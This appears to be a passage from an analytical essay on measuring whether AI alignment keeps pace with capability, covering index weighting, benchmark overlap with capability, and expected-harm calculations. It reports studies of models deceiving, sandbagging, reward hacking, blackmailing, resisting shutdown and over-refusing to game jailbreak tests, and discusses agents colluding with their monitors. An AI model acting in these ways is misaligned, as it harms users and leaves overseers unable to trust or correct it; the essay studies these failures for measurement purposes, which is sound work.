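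A statistical index would weight each behaviour in proportion to its loading, which is its correlation with the general factor. In their analysis, strategic deception has a loading of 0.963. Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, has a loading of 0.232, so it would get about a quarter as much weight as strategic deception. Its loading may be low partly because almost every model did well on it, with an average of 4.83 out of 5, which left little variation to correlate with anything else.

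Self-preservation was the only behaviour with a negative loading, −0.113. Petrova and Burden interpret this to mean that better-aligned models show less self-preservation. But on their scale 5 means exemplary conduct, so a negative loading suggests that better-aligned models do slightly worse on these scenarios. With 24 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.3, so neither interpretation has much support. An index built from these loadings would give self-preservation a small negative weight, so a model could raise its score by resisting shutdown more.

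### Ceilings, rare failures and changing judges

Many conduct tests have little headroom. Under the ECI's weighting formula, a test that a model passes 99% of the time gets about 1/25 the weight of an equally steep and noisy test that it passes half the time. That makes sense for school-level maths problems, which reveal little about a strong model, but much less sense for sabotage, because the difference between failing once in a hundred attempts and once in ten thousand could matter more than everything else in the index.

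Measuring changes in rare failures also requires very large samples. Evaluators need about 2,300 sessions for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in a failure rate from 2% to 1%, and about 470,000 to detect a fall from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000. If they see no failures in n sessions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so even 3,671 sessions without a failure would only rule out rates above roughly one in 1,200. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that companies need to make AI "millions of times safer", but no sample of this size could confirm such a large improvement.

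Errors by the judge matter more when failures are rare. Suppose a judge catches every real failure but also wrongly flags 1% of clean sessions. If the true failure rate halves from 1% to 0.5%, the measured rate falls only from about 2% to 1.5%. Transluce tried to limit this problem by designing its rubrics to avoid false positives in severe cases.

A new judge can create a false trend. Petrova and Burden compared their judge with people on 50 scenarios and found a strong correlation of 0.84, but the scores differed by an average of 0.54 points on the five-point scale. Random errors would largely cancel out over 904 scenarios, but a consistent difference between an old judge and a new one would remain. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.33 points higher than Claude 4 Sonnet, so a replacement judge stricter by that amount could hide the whole improvement. Evaluators can solve this with fairly little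 work by keeping old transcripts and having the new judge score them again, a form of overlap linking.

Rescoring does not help when the auditor changes, because a better auditor would have held different conversations. Evaluators would have to audit the old models again. The same applies when they add harder scenarios, as OpenAI did after its long-running model failed. If a model passes 99% of the old scenarios and 60% of an equal number of new ones, its combined score is about 80%, although its behavior has not changed. Running earlier models on the new scenarios would link the two tests, but a model that can work for only a few minutes cannot reach the opportunities for misbehavior that arise after several hours.

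Building tests from one model's failures introduces a further bias. That model is known to fail these scenarios, while its predecessor and successor may fail different ones, so both could look better aligned than it even if all three are equally well behaved. Developers can reduce the bias by drawing new scenarios from the failures of several models. Outsiders can also check whether the choice of tests is reasonable. In November 2026, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described plans for a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

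Designers of an industry-wide index also have to choose which models to count. Trends in the ECI usually follow the best model, which is reasonable because one very capable model is enough to show what AI can do, but one well-behaved model does not stop the others from causing harm. In Petrova and Burden's data, the best model passed 90.0% of scenarios, while the median pass rate was 63.9% and the lowest was 42.8%. Weighting models by usage would better reflect the conduct people encounter, but the index could then improve just because users switched to a better-behaved model.

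## When alignment benchmarks measure capability

Some alignment tests also reward general ability. A model that knows more will usually score higher on a test of truthfulness, even if it is no more inclined to tell the truth. Suppose every point of capability adds half a point to an alignment index, and better conduct adds another 5 points a year. If capability growth doubles from 10 points a year to 20, growth in the alignment index rises from 10 points a year to 15. Alignment progress appears to have sped up by half, although conduct is still improving at the same pace. This overlap distorts even a comparison of accelerations, which doesn't require the two indices to share a unit.

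### The 2024 study

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured the overlap for about two dozen safety benchmarks and metrics. They started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. They rescaled each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then combined the benchmarks using principal component analysis. A model's capability score is

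Cᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼzᵢⱼ,

where zᵢⱼ is model i's rescaled score on benchmark j and wⱼ is that benchmark's weight. This score captured 70.8% of the variation across the 12 benchmarks. It put Mixtral 8x22B at 4.85 and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B at −7.56. A separate analysis of 27 base models gave broadly similar results.

They then compared each safety benchmark with the capability score using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both rank the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. On every safety benchmark, a higher score meant a safer model.

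| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups equally | 0.33 |
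| Human jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests disguised by people | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. By that standard, several safety benchmarks measured capability as well as the tests designed for it. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. That half includes QuALITY and GPQA, which few people would put in an index of conduct. Researchers use them to study how people could supervise models that know more than they do.

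The highest correlations mostly come from tests of what a model knows. ETHICS checks whether a model can recognise a moral problem, and a model could get full marks while ignoring morality in its own actions. MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure conduct, and more capable models did worse on both. The paper suggests this distinction between knowledge and conduct but warns against relying on it without measuring the correlation.

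A benchmark that measures ability can also have a strong negative correlation with capability. WMDP contains questions about dangerous subjects and counts wrong answers as safe, so a model's score falls as it learns more biology. Including WMDP in an alignment index would make alignment appear to decline as capability grew, even if models never helped anyone build a weapon.

The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of test. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better. For a model that is right with probability p and always states confidence c, it equals

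(p − c)² + p(1 − p).

The first term measures calibration, but the second depends only on accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time and always says 60% is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time but always says 99% is overconfident, yet it gets a better (lower) score of 0.10. In the study, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on MMLU, compared with 0.20 for a metric based only on the first term.

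### Results for newer models

These correlations describe models such as Llama-3 70B and may not apply to later ones. TruthfulQA scores at first fell as models grew, because larger models repeated more of the misconceptions in their training data. Scores then rose as models grew further. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum post about the study, predicted a similar reversal for sycophancy.

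In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to separate honesty from knowledge. They asked each model about a fact in neutral terms to establish what it believed, then put it under pressure to say something else. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the model's belief, whether or not the belief was true. GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Across 27 models, accuracy correlated positively with the computing power used in training (0.87), while honesty correlated negatively (−0.60). However, the benchmark doesn't count an answer as a lie if the model has no consistent belief to contradict. Weaker models probably have fewer consistent beliefs, so they may score as more honest partly because they know less.

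In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) came closest to repeating the 2024 analysis on recent models. They measured capability with MMLU and GPQA, and conduct with fictional scenarios that might lead a model to blackmail someone or leak information. They also tested resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's refusals. After testing models from 2024 and 2025, they added more models and repeated the analysis. The table below compares their results with those of Petrova and Burden, whose general alignment factor summarises 37 behaviours.

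| Study | Conduct measured | Models | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrova and Burden | General alignment factor | 19 | 0.72 |
| Wang and colleagues, first group | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | 21 | −0.44 |
| Wang and colleagues, all models | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | 40 | −0.16 |
| Wang and colleagues, first group | Resisting jailbreaks | 21 | 0.08 |
| Wang and colleagues, all models | Resisting jailbreaks | 41 | 0.34 |

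*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether agents choose dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of models' general quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the highest-rated models and among the least safe.

In the high correlation from Petrova and Burden, capability, measured by the ECI, accounts for about 52% of the variation in their alignment factor. With 19 models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.4 to 0.9, so the share could be roughly 15% to 80%. The correlation may also reflect investment more than overlap in the tests, since companies that can afford to train the most capable models can also afford more alignment work.

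Small samples make all these figures unstable. Wang and colleagues first found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks across seven models, but across 18 models it was 0.02. The evidence doesn't support applying the same correction to every alignment index, because some tests of conduct overlap heavily with capability and others hardly at all, and the overlap depends on which models researchers include.

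### Regressing alignment on capability

An obvious remedy is to estimate the alignment score that a model's capability predicts, and track how far the actual score lies above or below it. The regression is

Aᵢ = a + bCᵢ + eᵢ,

where Aᵢ is model i's alignment score and Cᵢ its capability, for which the ECI is one option. The residual eᵢ shows how much better or worse the model behaves than is typical for its capability.

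Suppose the regression predicts an alignment score of 60 for a model with an ECI of 130, and 80 for one with an ECI of 150. An old model at 130 scores 65, and a new one at 150 scores 82. The alignment score has risen by 17 points, but the residual has fallen from 5 to 2. The new model behaves better than the old one, but its lead over equally capable models is smaller than the old model's was.

Residuals average zero across the models used to fit the line, so if an index-maker fits a new line to each year's models, the average will be zero every year, even if the whole industry improves. Keeping the first year's line would avoid this. But later models are usually more capable than any in the first year, so the index would depend on extending the line beyond the data used to fit it.

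Fitting one line to several years of models creates a different problem, because capability and alignment may both rise over time for unrelated reasons. Suppose alignment training adds 10 points a year to the alignment score while the ECI rises by 15 points a year, and neither affects the other. The two series are almost perfectly correlated, so the regression estimates b at 0.67, attributes the whole improvement to capability, and leaves a residual with no trend. A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* made this objection to the 2024 correlations, pointing out that more capable models tend to be newer and so may have benefited from more safety research. A co-author agreed that the correlations do not show causation.

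Adding the release date tᵢ to the regression, as Ivanov did when studying pretraining loss, could separate the two:

Aᵢ = a + bCᵢ + gtᵢ + eᵢ.

Here g is the annual improvement among models of equal capability. Estimating it requires old and new models with similar capability, such as a large model from 2024 and a small one from 2026. If the correlation between capability and release date is 0.9, the margin of error on g is 2.3 times as wide as it would be with no correlation.

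Even a perfect estimate of b could remove real improvements in alignment, because behaving well sometimes requires ability. An agent cannot avoid a dangerous action that it doesn't recognise as dangerous. R-Judge tests this skill by having models label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Wang and colleagues found that balanced accuracy on R-Judge, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, correlated at 0.71 with MMLU. If an agent does less harm because it has got better at spotting danger, the residual leaves out that benefit.

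Ren and colleagues would accept this loss, since they want safety researchers to concentrate on problems that greater capability will not solve. That is a good reason to ignore the overlap when allocating research money, but not when measuring how safely models behave, because people benefit when models do less harm, even if the improvement comes from greater capability.

Differences between companies can also mislead. One company might make capable, well-behaved models while another makes weaker, worse-behaved ones. Alignment could then rise by a point for every point of capability across the two companies, even if it doesn't change with capability within either one. If the first company then released a model 10 points more capable that behaved exactly as its predecessor did, the residual would fall by 10 points.

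In the larger sample, Wang and colleagues found that the correlation between capability and conduct within companies that had at least four models varied in sign, averaging −0.14 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and 0.26 for resisting jailbreaks. After they adjusted for capability, the company that made a model still accounted for about a third of the remaining variation in the first measure and over half in the second. A line fitted across companies is therefore a poor predictor of how one company's models will behave as they become more capable. One researcher who worked on the 2024 study also thinks its method makes most sense for models with similar training or from the same family.

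### Changing alignment while holding capability fixed

An experiment can avoid these problems by giving one model different alignment training and checking that its capability stays about the same. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, did this for ten kinds of failure. AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ran the experiments.

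For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open-weight model. They proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and saw one another's results. They could not use benchmark questions or copy answers from a stronger model. The study measured progress on each benchmark as the share of headroom closed:

(score after training − score before)/(perfect score − score before).

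If training raises a score from 60% to 90%, it closes 75% of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks, so a method that left the score on one benchmark unchanged got zero overall.

| Failure | Headroom closed by the best method |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% |
| Deception | 82% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% |
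| Jailbreaks | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Privacy violation | 57% |
| Power seeking | 41% |
| Hallucination | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
| Sycophancy | 26% |

These percentages are somewhat too high, because each is the best of up to about 220 noisy results. They also don't show which failures are easiest to fix, since the study used different models and benchmarks for different failures. But for all ten failures, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing did better than no training in almost all automated audits.

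Using several benchmarks seems to have been essential. When the agents worked on only one prompt injection benchmark, they closed 70.9% of the headroom on it, but only 2.0% on a second benchmark and −11.9% on a third, where performance got worse. A model can also score well on a single jailbreak benchmark by refusing almost everything. In one test, methods that made models refuse too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the headroom, compared with 28.6% for methods that didn't.

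The study rejected any method that significantly reduced scores on MMLU, GSM8K or IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. This check could detect only losses of more than about 11 to 13 points. IFEval scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12.0 points for five of them. Each fall could be chance, but if rises and falls were equally likely, all ten would fall only about once in 1,000 times. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence because every run used the same 200 prompts, but capability probably fell a little. *ReSI* (2026), which studied a different safety training method, found smaller losses of 1.3 to 2.1 points on a more lenient version of IFEval.

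A small loss of capability strengthens the main conclusion, since greater general ability can't explain the improvement in behaviour. But the training could still have affected behaviour in ways unrelated to its content. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) controls for this by comparing models trained similarly on different text. The models trained on text meant to induce misbehaviour changed more, and the loss of capability was too small to explain the difference.

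Chen and colleagues also tried their approach on a much stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 developed the training data. The best result after about 60 hours used only about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on the study's audit measure, compared with 72% for the released model.

The study shows how much alignment training can change behavior at a roughly constant level of capability, but not how fast alignment is improving. Repeating it each year with the same starting models and computing budget would measure progress in alignment methods. The alignment of the models people use could progress at a different rate, because new abilities bring new failures. The study also covers only failures that existing tests can measure. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear during tasks that last for days,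 which make each experiment much longer. They worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get.

### When to remove the overlap

If an index is meant to show how much harm models cause, its makers can ask whether a more capable model with the same inclinations would do less harm in the situations tested. Greater capability often does reduce the harm from hallucination. For example, a model that understands a medical report better is less likely to mislead a patient about it, so the index should include that improvement. A higher score on ETHICS may show only that the model knows what people consider wrong, so the index should give it little weight without evidence that the model acts on this knowledge.

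An index meant to show whether alignment is keeping pace with capability should leave out as much of the overlap between them as possible, because otherwise the same progress counts on both sides of the comparison. Designing the tests to exclude the overlap is better than removing it by regression. Comparing a model's statements with its own beliefs removes much of the effect of knowledge, as does measuring calibration without accuracy. *AgentPerturb* (2026), which measures how much agents' performance drops when something disrupts their work, divides the drop by the undisturbed score. Without this division, weak agents could look robust because their scores had little room to fall.

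Designers also need to avoid rewarding incompetence. AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, counts a failed attempt as safe. Of 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared, Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score, 0.89, although it was one of the weakest on GPQA. It may have scored well partly because it failed at harmful tasks it attempted. A later model that was equally willing to do harm but better at it would score lower. Recording refusals separately from failed attempts would show whether willingness had changed.

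Where regression is the only option, index-makers should also publish the unadjusted scores and say which models they used to fit the line. Ren and colleagues warn that such adjustments rarely last. Early researchers on image recognition adjusted their robustness scores for general accuracy, but later work moved towards measures more closely tied to capability. If a test is designed to separate alignment from capability, people who report its scores don't have to remember to adjust them.

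## Putting capability and alignment in a common unit

Even if an alignment index had no overlap with capability, there would be no fixed way to convert its points into capability points. Analysts can try converting both indices into standard deviations, months of typical progress, shares of headroom closed, or expected harm.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Over a year, a model's time horizon doubles twice, from 4 hours to 16. Its rate of harmful acts, such as deleting files without permission, halves once, from 1 per 100 hours of work to 1 per 200.

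### Standard deviations across models

A common way to compare scores on different scales is to divide each gain by the standard deviation of the scores across a group of models. The result depends on which models are in the group. Time horizons doubled more than seven times between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so including old models greatly widens the spread in capability scores.

Suppose the standard deviation across all models is 2.5 doublings for the horizon and one halving for the rate of harmful acts. The year's progress is then 0.8 standard deviations for capability and 1 for alignment, so alignment leads. If the analyst includes only recent models, the standard deviation of the horizon might shrink to one doubling. Capability would then gain 2 standard deviations and take the lead, although the models' progress is the same.

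Dividing by the range between the worst and best models has a similar problem. The OECD handbook warns that outliers can distort this method, so one very badly behaved model could make the other models' alignment progress look small.

Fixing the group of models in advance would keep the unit stable. But it would still treat a typical difference between models in capability as equal to a typical difference in alignment, with no reason why they should be. If the chosen models all behaved almost equally well, a trivial improvement in behavior would count as many standard deviations.

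### Months of typical progress

Dividing an index's gain by its usual monthly gain converts the gain to months. In the example, suppose the horizon usually doubles every 6 months and the rate of harmful acts usually halves every 12. Both indices have then advanced 12 months in a year. This result is circular, because any index that grows at its usual pace advances one month per month. Even if the rate of harmful acts usually took ten years to halve, and took another ten to halve again, alignment would still appear to keep up with capability.

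Expressing progress in months at each measure's earlier rate can show whether it has sped up. If the horizon had been doubling every 6 months, three doublings in the next year would advance capability by 18 months. If the rate of harmful acts had been halving every 12 months, 1.25 halvings in that year would advance alignment by 15 months. Capability would have sped up more, but these figures don't show whether capability or alignment is ahead.

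### Share of headroom closed

Chen and colleagues used the share of headroom closed to compare training methods on the same benchmarks. Using it to compare capability with alignment requires a meaningful perfect score for each.

The rate of harmful acts has a natural limit of zero, so alignment closed 50% of its headroom in the example. The time horizon has no upper limit, so an analyst would have to choose one. Measured in doublings, capability closed 60% of its headroom if the ceiling is a 40-hour working week but only 37% if it is a 167-hour working month, so the choice of ceiling determines which side is ahead.

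Exam-style benchmarks have a maximum score, but it may not be attainable. On MMLU, GPT-4 closed 76% of the gap between GPT-3's score and 100%, but 87% of the gap to the highest legitimate score, about 93%. A perfect score on a conduct test also does not show perfect alignment, since the model may still misbehave in situations the test leaves out.

### Expected harm

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) cites an international standard that defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, adds how much people use a system, calculating expected loss as severity × probability × usage. Expected loss offers a way to connect capability and alignment because people give more capable models longer tasks, which create more opportunities for harm, while better-aligned models do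 less harm per hour.

Let λ be the rate of harmful acts per hour and T the length of a task in hours. Divide the task into n short intervals, each with a chance of about λT/n of containing a harmful act. The expected number of harmful acts is

n × λT/n = λT.

If the intervals are independent and λ is constant, the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − λT/n)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches

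P(clean task) = exp(−λT).

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) calculates the risk per step rather than per hour. If each step has a chance h of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful act in T steps is 1 − (1 − h)^T. For small risks, this is close to the continuous-time formula, 1 − e^(−hT). A 1% risk per step gives 3.94% over four steps, and a rate of 1% per hour gives 3.92% over four hours.

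Now suppose that people give the model in the example tasks as long as its time horizon, and that the number of tasks triples.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful acts per hour (λ) | 0.01 | 0.005 | Halved |
| Hours per task (T) | 4 | 16 | 4 times |
| Harmful acts per task (λT) | 0.04 | 0.08 | Doubled |
| Clean tasks | 96.1% | 92.3% | Down 3.8 points |
| Number of tasks | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 times |
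| Total hours of work | 4,000 | 48,000 | 12 times |
| Total harmful acts | 40 | 240 | 6 times |

The model does twelve times as much work and commits six times as many harmful acts, so it does less harm per hour of work. However, someone who gives it a single task is about twice as likely to suffer a harmful act. A company weighing harm against benefits might care most about harm per hour, while a regulator might care most about the total.

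Harm per task stays the same or falls only if

λ₀/λ₁ ≥ T₁/T₀,

where 0 and 1 mark the earlier and later dates. In other words, λ has to fall at least as fast as T grows. In the example it would have to fall to 1 in 400. Keeping the total number of harmful acts constant would require 1 in 1,200. Both sides of the inequality are ratios, so the result doesn't depend on any arbitrary unit. If task lengths doubled every 7 months, as time horizons have done since 2019, λ would have to halve every 7 months too.

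The same formula can express alignment in hours. The longest task that a model has a probability p of completing without a harmful act is

T_p = −ln(p)/λ.

This length rises from about 1 hour to about 2 for a 99% chance of a clean task. It doubles for any value of p, while the time horizon quadruples.

### Severity and coordination

Total expected harm is

H = N × λ × T × S,

where N is the number of tasks and S the average severity of a harmful act. If severity also rises fivefold, perhaps because companies give agents access to payment systems, total harm in the example rises 30-fold instead of sixfold. To keep it constant, λ would have to fall to 1 in 6,000.

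Growth in harm is easier to estimate than the level of harm because it depends only on how much each factor changes. An analyst who doesn't know whether the average incident costs $100 or $10,000 can still calculate the growth rate if the average cost stays the same. But if the mix of failures changes, the analyst needs to know their relative severity.

Multiplying averages can also understate expected harm if models misbehave more when the stakes are higher. Suppose harmful acts have a severity of 1 during half of a model's working hours and 9 during the other half, and the model commits 0.005 harmful acts per hour in the first half and 0.015 in the second. Multiplying the average rate of 0.01 by the average severity of 5 gives an expected harm of 0.05 per hour, but the correct figure is 0.07. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* describes a related problem in measuring how many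 accounts or systems an agent can reach. An attacker may activate permissions that the agent normally doesn't use, so the paper measures reach under attack instead of in ordinary operation.

The formula for clean tasks assumes that harmful acts are independent. If they always come in bursts of four, the expected number per task is still 0.08, but only 0.02 bursts occur per task. Then 98.0% of tasks are clean instead of 92.3%, but the rest each contain more harmful acts.

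Coordination between agents could be much more serious. Suppose all 3,000 tasks in the example run on the same day, and the company can repair up to 300 harmful acts a day at a cost of 1 each, with any beyond that costing 10 each. If the acts are independent, there will almost certainly be fewer than 300, and the expected cost is about 240. Suppose instead there is an 8% chance that every agent commits one harmful act, and otherwise none does. The expected number of harmful acts is still 240, but the expected cost is 0.08 × (300 + 2,700 × 10) = 2,184, about nine times as much.

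Agents could also coordinate with the models that monitor them. A monitor that stops 90% of harmful acts reduces λ to a tenth of its unmonitored value. If the monitor colludes with the agent, λ returns to its full value, so a small change in the models' goals could undo years of measured progress.

### Task length in actual use

The example assumes that people give models tasks as long as the models' time horizons, but a time horizon doesn't measure the length of the tasks people actually give them. METR (2026) warns that people can't delegate every task shorter than the horizon, because some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR also found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer than for software and research tasks.

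Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how long its programming agent, Claude Code, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, then declined somewhat. At the time, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly 5 hours. That figure is not directly comparable with Claude Code's working time, because a time horizon is measured by how long tasks take a person.

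OpenAI's data on its agent Codex show faster growth in exposure. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that weekly users rose more than fivefold between January and June 2026. The share of individual users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) puts that share at 25.6% in May. These figures don't measure average task length, since one long request is enough to count a user. A model estimated the task times, and OpenAI describes the estimates as directional rather than exact.

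If λ is constant, the expected number of harmful acts is λ multiplied by the total hours worked, regardless of the mix of long and short tasks. Developers could record those hours directly. If each Codex user did the same amount of work as before, a fivefold rise in users would require λ to fall to a fifth of its earlier value to keep the expected total from increasing. For comparison, the largest fall in failures between two versions in Petrova and Burden's tests was 64%, or a factor of 2.8, though those tests measured failures per scenario rather than per hour.

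The hours in λ and T must also both be human working time or both be model working time, because agents usually work faster than people. Suppose a task takes a person 16 hours and a model 4. If evaluators measure λ per hour of the model's time, multiplying it by 16 overstates the expected number of harmful acts fourfold. Existing measures of conduct mostly count failures per session or scenario, so analysts would need to know how long each one lasted.

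Hours may be the wrong measure for some harms. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes. Only two, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the run. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by agents, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Counting irreversible actions would probably measure exposure to serious harm better than counting hours. It would also account for the possibility that a more capable model needs fewer attempts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, which gives a weak model more opportunities to do damage.

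### Is the rate constant?

The assumption of a constant failure rate comes from survival analysis, the study of how long things last before they fail. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that it fitted METR's early data on task success fairly well. Under this assumption, a model with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task, which is equivalent to completing two one-hour tasks in a row. Ord later concluded instead, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the failure rate probably falls during a task.

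*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a graph of success against task length can't establish that an agent's failure rate falls during a task. If each task has a constant failure rate but the rate varies between tasks, most successes on long tasks come from those with low rates, so the graph flattens as if the rate fell over time.

Running each task twice helps show whether the failure rate changes during the task. If each task's failure rate is constant, a model is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as to succeed once at a two-hour task, even if some tasks are harder than others. If the rate rises during a task, succeeding twice at the shorter task is more likely. Zhao found this pattern in METR's older data for all five frontier models, which suggests that the failure rate rises during a task. In METR's newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained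 the human times. The pattern could also appear if human time is a poor guide to difficulty, so a proper test would require observing the same task at several lengths.

Whether the rate of harmful acts rises or falls during a task matters for the pace of alignment. Suppose the expected number of harmful acts grows in proportion to T^k, where T is task length and k is 1 for a constant rate, less than 1 for a falling rate and more than 1 for a rising rate. When tasks become four times as long and the rate at every moment halves, harmful acts per task stay the same if k is 0.5, double if k is 1, and quadruple if k is 1.5. We can't simply use Ord's or Zhao's results for k, because they concern task failure, and a model can fail harmlessly or succeed by breaking a rule.

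### Barak's comparison with a required level

People who say alignment isn't keeping pace sometimes compare it with the level people need rather than with the growth of capability. Barak makes this comparison in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026), arguing that alignment is improving too slowly for the rising stakes, though the piece sketches intuitions rather than data. People use more capable models where mistakes do more harm, so the required level of alignment keeps rising. Models still cheat on tasks, behave dishonestly and give way to deliberate attacks, so they are far less reliable than high-stakes uses require.

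The expected-harm formula can express this argument. If H* is the most harm that people are willing to accept, the highest acceptable rate of harmful acts is

λ* = H*/(N × T × S).

Alignment is adequate if λ is no higher than λ*. Both are rates of harmful acts per hour, so we can compare them without converting capability into alignment. Suppose people will accept 0.04 harmful acts per task. For 16-hour tasks, the limit is then one harmful act per 400 hours, and the model in the example, at one per 200 hours, has twice the acceptable rate. If λ halves every year, alignment is a year behind the requirement. But if people will accept 0.1 harmful acts per task, the model is still safe enough, even though its harmful acts per task have doubled to 0.08.

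Barak's conclusion therefore depends on how much harm is acceptable, but Barak gives no figure for this. Some evidence about reliability supports the conclusion. Ord calculates that, if the failure rate is constant, the horizon for 99% success is about a seventieth of the horizon for 50%. A model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of up to about 14 minutes, but this is an extrapolation. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of lengths, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them.

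Greater capability also doesn't automatically raise the stakes, because people choose how to use models. In Anthropic's sample, 73% of agents' actions appeared to have a person involved in some way, and the company concluded that people give models less freedom than the models can handle. That may change, since experienced users of Claude Code let it act without approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, so they haven't simply stopped supervising it.

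Barak finds it especially encouraging that there has been little evidence of scheming or collusion, so developers can still use models to monitor other models. Barak warns that if models did begin to scheme, even measuring their alignment would be hard. The observed λ could then stay below λ* while the true rate was above it. Barak also argues that developers need to align large groups of agents as well as individual models, and the example of 3,000 agents acting together supports this.

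Estimating λ* for real uses would require much better data. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes estimating how often a dangerous sequence of events begins, how likely it is to continue to the end, and how much harm would result. These estimates would produce figures such as annual damage in dollars, which regulators could compare with a limit. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes such modelling as being at an early stage compared with modelling in other safety-critical industries. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that public databases of AI incidents rarely, if ever, record exact costs.

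### Reporting a verdict

The units give conflicting results for the model in the example.

| Unit | Gain in capability | Gain in alignment | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations, all models | 0.8 | 1.0 | Alignment |
| Standard deviations, recent models | 2.0 | 1.0 | Capability |
| Months of typical progress | 12 | 12 | Tie by construction |
| Headroom closed, 40-hour ceiling | 60% | 50% | Capability |
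| Headroom closed, 167-hour ceiling | 37% | 50% | Alignment |
| Expected harm per task | Tasks 4 times as long | Harmful acts per hour halved | Capability |

Counting the rows that favour each side would prove nothing, because an analyst could add any number of ceilings or groups of models that favour one side. Analysts should instead exclude units that don't answer their question, then vary the assumptions behind the rest. A comparison in months can't show which side is ahead, and one in standard deviations doesn't measure harm. If the question is whether people are safer, analysts should use expected harm and vary the estimates of exposure, severity and λ.

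People who rank countries already make checks of this kind. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) uses 47 combinations of scaling methods, weights and averages to calculate a range for each country's rank. *Chapter 14 Sensitivity analysis*, part of a guide to composite indicators, distinguishes uncertainty analysis, which shows how much the results vary, from sensitivity analysis, which identifies the assumptions responsible.

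For the example, suppose analysts agree that λ halved and the number of tasks tripled, but are unsure about everything else. Tasks in actual use may have stayed the same length or become up to four times as long. Severity may have stayed the same or doubled, and k may lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. Harm then changes by these factors:

| | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per task, T^k × S/2 | 0.5 | 8 |
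| Total harm, N × T^k × S/2 | 1.5 | 24 |

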